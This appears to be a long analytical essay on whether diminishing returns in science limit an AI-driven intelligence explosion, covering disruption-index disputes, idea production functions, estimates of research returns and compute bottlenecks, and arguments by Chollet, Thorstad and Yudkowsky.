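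Inflation lowers the score in two ways, as the last two rows of the table show. A paper that cites more older work gives other people more references to cite, which raises R and pulls the score towards zero. Later authors with longer reference lists also have more room to cite both the paper and its predecessors, which moves papers from F to B. Neither change means the paper was less original. After adjusting for inflation, Petersen and colleagues found no real decline between 1995 and 2015, and The Economist reports their claim that disruptiveness may have risen after 2005.

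Wu and colleagues, who include Park, Leahey and Funk, reply that the steepest fall came between 1945 and 1990, before that period began. They also object that Petersen and colleagues left out papers with fewer than 10 references or more than 1,000 citations, which may be the disruptive ones. Both criticisms are fair, and a flat trend after 1995 doesn't rule out an earlier decline.

Park and colleagues also left R out of the formula, and the score still declined. When they shuffled the citations at random, keeping each paper's number of references and citations, this score stayed flat. They conclude that the decline is real and doesn't come from the way the network has grown.

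This deals with the first effect of inflation but not necessarily the second. If authors cited at random, hardly anyone would cite both a paper and one of its references, however long their lists were, so we would expect a flat line. Real authors often find older papers by following the reference list of a newer one, as in the citation model of *The Memory of Science*. If they now do this more often, because they have online databases and room for more references, B rises without any change in the ideas. So the decline may be a real change in how scientists cite but weak evidence about how original they are.

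Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*, found that the 2023 study was missing many patent citations at the start of the period and towards the end. According to the 2024 version of *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, disruption increased in several fields central to information technology when the missing citations were restored. This fits quite well with the breakthroughs Fort and colleagues found in the same industries.

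### The dispute in 2026

Nature published the critique and the reply together on 12 August 2026, three years after Holst and his co-authors submitted the critique. The title of the 2024 preprint called faulty records "the hidden drivers" of the decline, while the more cautious published title says they "can partially drive" it. In a statement from their university, VUB in Brussels, the critics still say that almost the entire decline disappears, but add that this doesn't mean science is becoming more groundbreaking. Park's business school, INSEAD, describes the decline as large and the criticism as refuted.

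Curry and Waltman, who work on research policy and scientometrics, declined to say which side was right. They blamed the closed data, which kept the critics from checking the original study directly and everyone else from checking either side. Holst and his co-authors have since posted another reply online. By late October the dispute was still not fully resolved, although Curry (2026), in *Meta Morsels 3*, saw signs of a possible compromise.

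Park, Leahey and Funk often point to the number of studies that agree with them. Wu and colleagues list 105 studies of trends in disruptiveness, most of which report a decline. Most of the 105 apply some version of the same index to a handful of databases, so they aren't independent and may share the same errors. The exceptions are more informative. One study found that AI papers became more disruptive after 2014, and another found the same for fetal surgery. Wu and colleagues argue that a purely mechanical error wouldn't make disruptiveness rise in young fields while it falls in others. That is a reasonable argument against attributing the whole decline to bad data, though reference lists may also have changed differently in different fields.

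Some of the 105 studies don't use citations. They apply similar methods to cars, mobile phones, Brazilian dance music and Japanese woodblock prints, and all find a decline. But they may still have the same problem as the citation studies. In the phone study, each company's first products scored highest. The first phone in a data set has few recorded predecessors, much like a paper whose reference list is missing, so it may score high for the same reason.

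The work on the text of patents is better evidence. Bowen and co-authors found that the average patent's disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. This can be consistent with the rise in breakthroughs per research dollar, because if firms file many more minor patents, the average falls even while the number of breakthroughs holds steady or grows. A falling average is therefore weak evidence that discoveries have become harder to make, since it may only show that people now write up smaller ones.

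### Fields that keep citing the same classics

In 2021 Johan Chu and James Evans published a related finding that depends much less on the disruption index. They found that as a field publishes more papers per year, a larger share of citations goes to papers that are already famous, the list of most-cited papers changes less from year to year, and a new paper is less likely ever to join it. They attribute this to readers who, faced with too many new papers, fall back on the ones everybody knows, so good new ideas struggle to get enough attention to catch on.

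Chu and Evans also found that new papers in large fields disrupt less. This result uses the disruption index, so the objections about missing references and citation inflation apply to it too. Their other results come from plain citation counts. A missing reference list removes a few citations from those counts but can't give an obscure paper a top score.

The stability of the most-cited list may partly be a statistical effect, however. If the leading papers in a small field each get about 25 citations a year, chance alone typically shifts each count by about 5, or 20%, which is enough to reshuffle the ranking. In a field a hundred times as large, the leaders might get 2,500 each, and chance would shift those counts by only about 50, or 2%. The list would barely change even if readers chose papers exactly as before. This effect can't explain why the most famous papers get a growing share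 of all citations, so that result is more reliable.

*The Memory of Science* reports that citations became more evenly spread, which seems to conflict with this. In the natural sciences, the share of papers still uncited after five years fell from about 30% for papers published in 1980 to about 10% for those from 2005. But this mostly concerns the least-cited papers, and the most famous ones can get further ahead in citations even as fewer papers are ignored completely. The falling share of citations that goes to recent papers fits the idea that new work has trouble getting noticed.

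Chu and Evans's main finding therefore holds despite the dispute over the index, but it concerns attention. Scientists may keep citing a classic because they are stuck, or because it describes a method that everyone still uses. But if Chu and Evans are right about the cause, more papers can make it harder for a field to recognise its best new ideas, and the literature could grow faster while knowledge grows more slowly.

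## How forecasts turn research effort into progress

Forecasters of automated research can set aside much of this dispute, because they only need to know how one output responds to research effort. For AI, that output is usually software efficiency, meaning how little computing power the software needs for a given task. Forecasters link effort to output with the idea production function, from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones, who later co-wrote Bloom and colleagues' study. The function's exponents determine whether automated research speeds up or fades, and published estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

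### The idea production function

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the ways to estimate this equation. Apart from a constant, it is

g = F^λ · A^(−β)

where A is the level of the output, g is its growth rate and F is research effort.

The exponent λ describes how well researchers can work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they partly duplicate each other's work, and doubling their number speeds up progress by only 41%. The exponent β describes how much harder research gets as the output improves. If β is 1, the same researchers achieve half the growth rate once A has doubled. If β is above zero, ideas are getting harder to find, in the sense that Bloom and colleagues use the phrase.

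Suppose effort and output both grow at steady exponential rates, g_F and g_A. The growing effort raises g by λ · g_F a year, and the growing difficulty lowers it by β · g_A. Since g is constant, the two must cancel:

λ · g_F = β · g_A

Rearranging gives the returns to research,

r = λ / β = g_A / g_F

If output grows by 20% a year while effort grows by 10%, r is 2. When growth is steady, cumulative effort rises at the same rate as yearly effort, so r is also the number of times output doubles each time cumulative effort doubles.

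### The threshold

So far people have supplied the effort. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains why software efficiency is a convenient output for this case. The amount of AI labour is the number of chips multiplied by the work that the software gets out of each chip. If the number of chips is fixed and the software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers. F is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

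g = A^λ · A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and each improvement speeds up the next. If λ is smaller, r is below 1 and growth fades. In the table, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes twelve months.

| r | β | Growth rate after each doubling | Length of successive doublings (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.41 times as high | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |
| 1 | 1 | unchanged | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
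| 0.5 | 2 | half as high | 12, 24, 48, 96 |

Automation can still make a difference when r is below 1. Suppose a company replaces its staff with a hundred times as many equally good AI researchers, λ is 0.5 and β is 0.7, so r is about 0.7. Progress immediately becomes ten times as fast. It then slows as A^(−0.2), so software has to become 100,000 times as efficient before progress returns to its old pace. This slowdown is so gradual that it might hardly matter. The example is weakest in assuming a sudden jump in effort, because economists have fitted the equation to effort that grew gradually, and nobody has seen what happens when it rises a hundredfold overnight.

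With r at 2, the doubling times in the table add up to about 41 months, after which the formula gives infinity. Ord thinks this result depends on treating the loop as instantaneous. But somebody has to develop and train each improved system before it can work on the next one. If every trip around the loop takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many trips fit into any finite period, and A stays finite.

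Ord's argument removes the infinity from the forecast, but growth can still accelerate and A can still become enormous. In an extreme example, each trip adds A² to A. Starting from 1, the first five trips give 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that training runs can currently take three months or more. At three months per trip, the five trips would take fifteen months.

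### Why harder ideas don't settle the matter

Bloom and colleagues' two best-known cases fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The last column of the table shows the research effort needed to keep the growth rate constant after output doubles, if λ is 1.

| | Growth of output per year | Growth of effort per year | r | Effort needed after output doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 1971–2014 | 35% | 6.7% | 5.2 | 1.14 times as much |
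| US economy, 1948–2014 | 1.4% | 5.2% | 0.27 | 13 times as much |

Ideas are getting harder to find both in chip research and in the economy as a whole. But doubling research effort each time output doubled would be far more than is needed to sustain steady growth in chips, and far too little to sustain it in the economy.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a loop for chips in 1985. In his model, which Ord retells, AI systems take over the research behind Moore's law. If computing speed first doubles in two years, these AI researchers then work twice as fast, and the next doubling takes one year. Each later doubling also takes half as long as the one before, so the formula gives infinite speed after four years.

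Solomonoff ignored diminishing returns, but including them, with figures from the chip industry, changes the result little. With r at 5.2 and λ at 1, the doublings take 24 months, then about 14, then about 8, and the whole series adds up to four years and eight months. This would be unrealistic as a forecast, since the industry also needs new factories, which take years to build and cost more each time. But the calculation already includes the 18-fold fall in chip research productivity in Bloom and colleagues' data, so it shows that even a steep fall can matter little when output grows fast enough.

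### What a change of unit does

A value of r is meaningful only with the unit used to measure progress. If an engineer counts the transistors along one edge of a square chip instead of those on the whole chip, the new figure is the square root of the old one. It therefore grows half as fast, and r drops from 5.2 to 2.6 even though the research hasn't changed.

The threshold has to change as well. In general, let effort depend on output as

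F = A^η

where η (eta) is the conversion from output into research effort. Substituting this gives g = A^(λη−β), so growth accelerates when

r · η > 1

If the number of AI researchers is proportional to the number of transistors on a chip, η is 1. If we instead count the transistors along one edge, the number of researchers is proportional to the square of that count, so η is 2. The product of r and η is 5.2 either way (5.2 × 1 or 2.6 × 2), because replacing A by A^k multiplies r by k and divides η by k.

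Mistakes happen when someone converts r into a new unit but leaves the threshold at 1. Measured by the fourth power of productivity, the US economy has an r of about 1.1, but this is no reason to expect explosive growth. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out more generally that the level of technology "has no natural units", so data can only determine combinations such as r · η.

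Taking a logarithm distorts r more than taking a power does, because it turns exponential growth into linear growth. Suppose that knowledge grows by one unit a year while research effort grows by 5% a year. When the stock of knowledge is 10, it grows by 10% a year and r is 2. When the stock is 100, it grows by 1% a year and r is 0.2, so r has crossed the threshold even though the process hasn't changed. If the forecaster uses 2 to the power of knowledge instead, r stays constant. Erdil and colleagues recommend choosing whichever version of A eventually grows exponentially when effort does. That is sensible advice for fitting the equation, but it doesn't give a value for η.

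The conversion also depends on whether the loop includes making more machines. In an appendix, Erdil and colleagues model an economy in which machines do the research and output pays for more machines. If doubling the machines multiplies output by 2^α, growth explodes when r + α is above 1. With α at 0.8, an r of just over 0.2 is enough, and the US economy would meet that condition. An r of 0.27 is therefore far too low for explosive growth if AI labour merely keeps pace with productivity, but it could be enough if machines also build the machines.

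Software efficiency avoids most of these problems because η is 1 almost by definition, at least for the efficiency of running AI systems. Many estimates instead measure the efficiency of training them, which may improve at a different rate. Ord also objects that a model built on efficiency accounts for growth in the number of AI workers but not in their intelligence. He regards such a model as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could work on intelligence too. That seems right, but nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a more intelligent one is worth.

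### Estimates of r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of output by the growth rate of effort, as in the chip case. Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method, and it can go badly wrong, as it does for Stockfish, a free chess program. Stockfish's developers test each proposed change by having versions of the program play each other, so the number of tests per day is a rough measure of effort. Tests grew by 23% a year and efficiency by 55%, so the naive method gives an r of 2.4. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the whole equation to the detailed record from 2013 to 2024, they got 0.83.

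The two results differ because division assumes that growth is already steady. In the fitted equation, tests growing by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19%. The rest of the 55% is temporary, as expected for a young project with easy improvements still to make. AI is also a young field, so its simple ratios could be too high for the same reason. The estimate for chess has a standard error of 0.15, so values slightly above 1 are possible.

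Erdil and colleagues estimated r at about 0.25 for the US economy, close to the 0.32 implied by Bloom and colleagues' results, but they couldn't show that research effort affected productivity at all. Research effort and productivity rose so smoothly together that 66 years of data contain about as much information on λ and β separately as three unrelated observations would. The estimate of r is fairly precise only if we assume that research drives productivity. Most people believe that with good reason, but the belief has to rest on other evidence.

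For four kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement. They measured effort by the number of different authors who published on the subject. The third column of the table follows from their figures, and the ranges cover 90% of the probability.

| Software | Efficiency doubles every | Number of authors doubles every | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 13 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
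| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 18 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Logic solvers (SAT) | 2 years | 8 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. SAT solvers look for values that make a logical formula true, and linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints.

These numbers are less reliable than they look. The two-year doubling for logic solvers comes from a remark that software had improved at least as much as hardware, combined with the usual figure for Moore's law. Erdil and colleagues also had to start from an assumed range for r. They chose a very wide one, from about 0.03 to 37 and centred on 1, but with so little data it still affects the results. For linear programming, for example, simple division gives 1.5 and their method gives 1.1.

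The high figure for logic solvers also doesn't mean they are about to improve themselves. Better solvers don't do the work of the people who design them, so η is close to zero in that field. Among these fields, computer vision and reinforcement learning are closest to the AI systems that might do AI research.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of the research group Epoch AI extended this work to language models in 2025, using the number of papers on the subject to measure research effort. According to Tadepalli, they estimated 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (range 0.73 to 2.09). The language model estimate is one of the few with a range entirely above 1.

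Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's central estimates to calculate the effect of full automation. If r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed AI progress, it would become ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half.

Ho and Whitfill's second approach replaces papers with the staff and computing power of one company, OpenAI, since late 2022. They express growth as continuous yearly rates, in which 0.69 is one doubling a year:

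| | Growth rate per year | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Computing power for research | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Staff | 0.85 | 2.3 |

Computing power accounts for about two thirds of research spending, so they give it a weight of 0.67 and staff a weight of 0.33. Research effort then grows by

0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

and r is 1.1 / 1.15, or 0.96. That is about half the estimate from papers, and just below the threshold. If staff alone counted as effort, r would be 1.1 / 0.85, or 1.3. So the decision to count computing power as part of research effort is enough to move OpenAI from one side of the threshold to the other.

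### When computing power is the bottleneck

In a software intelligence explosion, the number of AI researchers grows but the number of chips doesn't. With weights of two thirds and one third, research effort is

F = K^0.67 · L^0.33

where K is computing power for experiments and L is labour. If K is fixed and L grows in proportion to A, effort grows only as A^0.33. The conversion η is therefore 0.33, and r has to exceed 3 instead of 1. Ho and Whitfill make the same adjustment by cutting r to a third and keeping the threshold at 1. Their estimate from company data falls from 0.96 to 0.32, and their estimates from papers fall from 1.89 and 1.26 to about 0.6 and 0.4.

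A compute bottleneck of this kind would rule out a software intelligence explosion under any of their central estimates. But the adjustment assumes that labour can replace computing power to a moderate degree. A shortage of chips would matter less if researchers could replace experiments more easily by thinking harder about which ones to run, and much more if they couldn't replace them at all.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which firms shift from one input to another when their relative price changes by 1%. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive a different condition for an explosion depending on its value:

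| Elasticity σ | Relationship of labour and computing power | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Each can largely replace the other | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | The formula above, with weights of two thirds and one third | r above 3 |
| Below 1 | Each is of little use without the other | Research gets easier as software improves |

The last condition is extremely hard to meet. Once every chip is in use, additional researchers add almost nothing, so progress can accelerate only if ideas become easier to find. If they did, human researchers could set off explosive progress without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, and almost everything Bloom and colleagues measured suggests that ideas are getting harder to find.

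One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, comes from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period computing power became much cheaper compared with researchers' wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, so labour and computing power look like good substitutes.

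But AI models also became much larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which researchers learn only from experiments close to the size of the latest models. Computing power got cheaper, but the experiments grew so much that each one became more expensive. The companies didn't respond by replacing experiments with staff, and the estimate of σ is −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for inputs that can't replace each other at all.

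The two versions use the same 27 yearly observations and lead to opposite forecasts. If the first version were right, accounting for model size shouldn't have changed its result, but it changed the result completely. The second version, however, depends heavily on a guess. Whitfill and Wu had one report of OpenAI's research computing, for 2024, when it was a third of the computing used for training. They applied that ratio to every company in every year, which amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed. That assumption makes it hard to learn from the data how companies trade off staff against experiments.

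The more important question is probably whether experiments have to be large. Researchers already use small training runs to predict how larger ones will turn out. If a run at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, a company can do a thousand times as many. A fixed advantage of this sort doesn't change the conditions in the table, as Whitfill and Wu point out, but an advantage that kept growing would. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed. Small experiments may become less informative as the largest models grow, but researchers might also get better at extrapolating from them.

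Better software could also ease the bottleneck directly. If a new algorithm halves the computing power needed both to train and to run AI systems, a company can carry out twice as many experiments with twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs double along with A, so η returns to 1 and the threshold for r is again 1, whatever the value of σ. This works only while the company keeps experimenting on models of the same ability. If it uses the freed computing power to build more capable models, the number of full-size experiments stays the same. A company could therefore avoid the bottleneck for some time by reducing the computing power its current models need instead of making them more capable, although it's unclear how long it would want to.

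### An estimate with two conditions

Tadepalli's estimate, published in October 2026, is the newest. He objects that the usual equation treats enough weak researchers as equal to any strong one. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only humans can do, and derives two conditions for an explosion. The cost of running AI systems and the share of human-only tasks both have to fall fast enough.

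The condition on cost is r again, applied to the efficiency of running AI systems. Tadepalli combines four measures of efficiency growth and divides by the growth of staff at leading AI companies, 0.86 a year. Doing the division for each measure separately shows how much they disagree:

| What became cheaper | Growth rate per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model that reaches a fixed score on science questions | 1.17 | 1.36 |
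| Training a language model to a fixed performance | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Training an image classifier to a fixed performance | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Training a language model, counting only gains that don't depend on its size | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Weighted average | 0.92 | 1.07 |

The first measure gets half the weight because it is closest to the input the forecasting model requires, but it is based on a few openly available models over a short period.

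The very low figure comes from researchers who retrained old models with and without individual improvements. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes that help more at larger scale. If that is right, much of the past progress in efficiency may have depended on companies using ever more computing power, which a software intelligence explosion has to do without. Tadepalli gives this measure a weight of only one sixth, and someone who gave it more weight would get a much lower r.

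For the condition on human tasks, Tadepalli uses data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of tasks that AI systems complete half the time, where length is how long the task would take a skilled person. Since 2023 that length has doubled about every 131 days. From the range of task lengths in METR's tests, he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. He attributes 46% of the growth in task length to software and the rest to more computing power. His central estimate for this condition is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, and any value above 1 is enough.

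The cost condition is much tighter, with a central estimate of 1.07 and a range of 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli drew all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion. It reflects how he chose to combine the published evidence, and the model leaves out experiments. Including computing power for experiments, as in Ho and Whitfill's second approach, would raise the growth of effort from 0.86 to 1.15 and lower r to 0.80. This would still leave out the effect of holding the number of chips fixed.

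In his data, the estimate of r also depends heavily on whose effort is counted. Staff at leading AI companies more than doubled every year, but research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by about 23% a year. Dividing by the sector's growth instead raises r from 1.07 to about 4.4. Erdil and colleagues describe this as a general problem with young fields, where a narrow count of researchers starts from almost nothing and so grows much faster than a broad one. The narrow count misses ideas that companies take from elsewhere, and the broad one includes many people whose work never affects the leading models. The right value of r is presumably somewhere between the two estimates, but that range is wide enough to support very different forecasts.

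### How paper counts bias the estimates

In terms of doubling times, r is simple:

r = doubling time of effort / doubling time of output

Suppose software efficiency doubles every year.

| Effort doubles every | r |
|---|---|
| 9 months | 0.75 |
| 1.5 years | 1.5 |
| 3 years | 3 |

If the number of papers doubles every 1.5 years, a forecaster who uses it to measure research effort will report an r of 1.5. But if researchers have been splitting their work into more and more papers, effort may have doubled only every three years, in which case r is 3. Paper counts that exaggerate the growth of effort therefore make both r and the likelihood of an explosion look lower than they are.

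Unpublished research has the opposite effect. If companies do a growing share of the research and don't publish it, true effort may have doubled every 9 months while papers doubled every 18 months. The forecaster would still estimate r at 1.5, but its true value would be 0.75, and the loop that seemed to accelerate would fade.

Errors in paper counts affect r only if they change over time. If the counts had always missed half of all research, or always overstated it by the same factor, their growth rate would still be right, and so would r.

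The bias from splitting papers was probably small for the years that the published estimates cover. Li and colleagues found that nearly all the growth on arXiv between 2022 and 2025 came from additional authors, so the number of papers roughly tracked the number of authors. Counting authors, as Erdil and colleagues do, avoids this bias, but it exaggerates the growth of effort when many newcomers arrive, because a student who helps with one paper counts as much as someone who works on the subject full time.

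Secrecy is probably the bigger problem for language models. Ho and Whitfill's estimate is 1.89 from papers but 0.96 from OpenAI's staff and computing power, and unpublished company research would create a gap in this direction. Papers also leave out the growth in computing power, which contributed more than staff growth under their weights. But the gap may exaggerate the error in the estimate from papers, because OpenAI began small and grew much faster than the wider field whose ideas it uses.

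More recent data could reverse the balance. Since September 2024, monthly submissions to arXiv have doubled in two years instead of eight. If output doubled every year in both periods, a forecaster who treated submissions as research effort would estimate r at about 8 for the earlier period and 2 for the later one, even if the returns to research had not changed. Company headcounts are also becoming unreliable, because they leave out the research that AI agents do. Tadepalli could ignore this omission because AI had supplied only a small share of the effort in the years he studied. For later years, Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and the computing power that runs AI researchers.

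## Whether diminishing returns in science rule out an intelligence explosion

Science already improves itself, because researchers use each result to get the next one. If centuries of exponentially growing effort have produced only steady progress, an AI system that does research on AI may do no better. The best-known version of this argument is *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), by the AI researcher François Chollet.

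### Exponential effort and linear progress

Chollet thinks patent counts measure how many people work in a field, not how fast it advances. He says much the same about papers, because the average researcher writes about as many as before. The evidence on papers per author supports him on this point.

His evidence about progress is more impressionistic. By the figures he cites, the number of scientists doubled every fifty years from 1500 to 1900, then grew about tenfold in fifty years. Yet he judges that physics advanced no further between 1940 and 1990 than in the fifty years before. Computers became a million times faster after 1960, but in his view the stock of good algorithms became only a few times larger. He later added a note that Collison and Nielsen's survey of scientists supports his view, though the survey covers only Nobel-winning discoveries.

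Chollet returned to the subject in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), arguing that when one part of a system improves, the other parts become bottlenecks. He thinks human brains were never a significant bottleneck in AI design, so better brains won't change its pace much. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that an intelligence explosion is possible, quotes much of the essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he founded.

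### A field with a hundred discoveries

Chollet supported the 2012 argument with two small models. One simulates a field of 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random required effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time, each with 100 points of effort, and choose the remaining discoveries that give the most impact for that effort. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher achieved an impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246.

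Chollet's own numbers don't fit his conclusion that impact falls exponentially, which would mean that each researcher achieves the same fraction of what the previous one did. In his numbers, the second researcher achieved 39% as much as the first, but the third achieved 79% as much as the second.

A square-root law fits much better, and it follows from the set-up, although Chollet doesn't derive it. Suppose the researchers take discoveries in order of impact per unit of effort, and have so far taken everything with a ratio above t. As long as t is at least 1, adding up those discoveries gives, on average,

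total effort = 1,667 / t²

total impact = 3,333 / t

Since n researchers have 100n points of effort, their total impact is about 816 · √n. The table compares this with the simulation and with a constant fraction of 39%.

| Researcher | Simulation | Square-root law | Constant fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 801 | 816 | 801 |
| Second | 310 | 338 | 310 |
| Third | 246 | 259 | 120 |
| Tenth | – | 132 | 0.2 |

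The law holds for about the first sixteen researchers, who together achieve two thirds of the impact available in the field. In a field with a million discoveries, it would hold for more than 160,000 researchers.

As with Rescher's square-root rule, impact in the simulation still grows exponentially when effort does, but with twice the doubling time, until the field starts to run out. So the simulation does show diminishing returns, with an r of 0.5, but they aren't steep enough to turn exponential effort into linear progress. That would require impact to grow with the logarithm of effort, as in Rescher's law.

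### An AI that runs out of discoveries

In Chollet's other model, an AI does research on itself. Each discovery has less impact than the last by a constant factor, and the AI works at a speed proportional to its total impact so far. If the first discovery has an impact of 1 and each later one has half the impact of the one before, the total can never exceed

1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2

The AI's speed therefore levels off while its discoveries keep shrinking, so its progress falls towards zero, as Chollet describes.

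This conclusion follows from assuming a finite total. If the field contains only 2 units of impact, every researcher will stall at 2, however fast or clever. Let C be the total available and S the impact so far. Because the discoveries shrink by a constant factor, the impact of the next one is proportional to what is left, 1 − S/C. The speed of discovery is proportional to S, so, treating discoveries as continuous,

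dS/dt = c · S · (1 − S/C)

where c is a constant. This is the logistic curve, which Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz also fitted to publication counts. Growth is nearly exponential at first, and S rises fastest when it reaches half of C.

How much the AI achieves before it stalls depends on C, which Chollet doesn't estimate. If AI systems can become only twice as capable as they are when the loop starts, nothing dramatic happens. If they can become a million times as capable, they double almost nineteen times before progress is at its fastest. Chollet concedes that progress could look exponential early on if there were enough big discoveries to make, and that infinitely many discoveries would change the result of his simulation.

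His two models don't fit together, either. He uses the simulation to justify the constant shrinkage in the AI model, but the simulation gives a square root. Let E be the total effort spent so far. If S = √E, and the AI supplies effort at a rate equal to S, then

dS/dt = (1 / 2√E) · S = ½

So an AI working in Chollet's simulated field would improve by the same amount every year, with no extra hardware, until the field was nearly exhausted.

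Chollet also considers the objection that scientists keep opening new fields. He answers it by applying his model to the fields themselves, assuming that the stock of possible new fields is finite and that each is less important than the last. His answer therefore relies on the assumption in dispute. He had no data for any of this, and he told readers to treat the model as something they'd read on a random blog.

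### Thorstad's burden of proof

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that sustained, accelerating growth is an extraordinary prediction that needs strong evidence, and he thinks nobody has provided it. He doesn't claim that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Accelerating trends often end. For example, a well-known 1960 model projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but population growth later slowed.

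Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easy fish first. He grants that AI systems would cope better with the burden of knowledge, but he calls the shortage of easy discoveries "a feature of problems, not agents". He adds that even a slow decline in research productivity becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement.

The research effort needed to keep up the pace compounds with each doubling of output, but the effort available also grows. In Thorstad's example of computer chips, each doubling raised the effort needed by a factor of only 1.14. Over twenty doublings, the effort needed grows to about 14 times its original level. If AI labour had grown in proportion to output, it would be about a million times its original level.

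His point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine tenths of a process become instantaneous and the last tenth stays the same, the whole process becomes ten times as fast and can't get any faster. That arithmetic is right for a fixed process, but researchers can sometimes change the process, for instance by replacing one slow experiment with several quick ones. Nobody knows how often that will work in AI.

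Thorstad also points to physical limits. Transistors are already about ten atoms wide, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These limits concern hardware, so they count against an explosion that depends on better chips, but not against a software intelligence explosion.

Thorstad's most distinctive argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites Neil Thompson and co-authors, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and Thorstad finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

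The finding of linear improvement in chess and Go depends on the unit. Elo ratings are logarithmic. A gain of about 120 points doubles a player's odds against the same opponent, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in odds. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure that has grown exponentially. METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete is a decent candidate, though it doesn't measure how much research a system can do.

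An explosion also doesn't require intelligence to grow as fast as hardware. With r at 5.2 for chips, the condition r · η > 1 holds when η is above 0.19. To meet that condition over those fifty years, the 33-million-fold increase in transistors would have had to make computers only about 28 times as useful for chip research. Nobody can check this against the past, because computers weren't doing the research, but a 28-fold gain is much more plausible than a 33-million-fold one.

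Thorstad makes a stronger case against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who modelled an explosion in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom wrongly assumed that research effort had stayed roughly constant while computing doubled every eighteen months, which would mean that improvements get easier as systems get better. Effort in chip research actually rose 18-fold. But an explosion doesn't need improvements to get easier.

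Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI made a similar point in the discussion under Harris's *Summary* (2024) of Thorstad's paper. He wrote that standard growth models predict accelerating growth even with strong diminishing returns, provided that AI can do most kinds of work and that output can pay for more AI. Thorstad, a leading sceptic of an intelligence explosion, replied that he had never called diminishing returns decisive. They were one of his five reasons for doubt, he said, and stronger assumptions about growth could always outweigh them. He also distinguished accelerated growth, which has jumped to a faster pace, from accelerating growth, which keeps getting faster.

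### Researchers who don't improve

Yudkowsky broadly agrees with Chollet that scientific progress has looked linear recently. He blames human bureaucracies and suspects physics may be running out of discoveries. But he doesn't think human science is a good guide to what AI could do.

His reason is that scientists have gained better instruments, libraries and computers, but still work with much the same brains as in 1517. Einstein's brain wasn't a hundred times larger than other people's, or ten thousand times faster. Every new scientist also has to start learning from scratch. But engineers could enlarge, speed up and copy an AI system.

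Yudkowsky's argument is compatible with Thorstad's fishing pond analogy. Thorstad is describing how quickly discoveries get harder to make, and Yudkowsky how quickly researchers could improve. We have a lot of historical evidence about how discoveries get harder, but almost none about what happens when researchers become more capable. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore a good reason not to forecast the pace of AI research from the past pace of science, but it doesn't provide an alternative estimate.

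He offers one case where an AI system overtook accumulated human knowledge. In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level in three days without studying any human games. But Go is unusually favourable, because a program can play millions of games against itself and the rules settle who won each one. An AI researcher often has to run an expensive experiment to find out whether an idea works.

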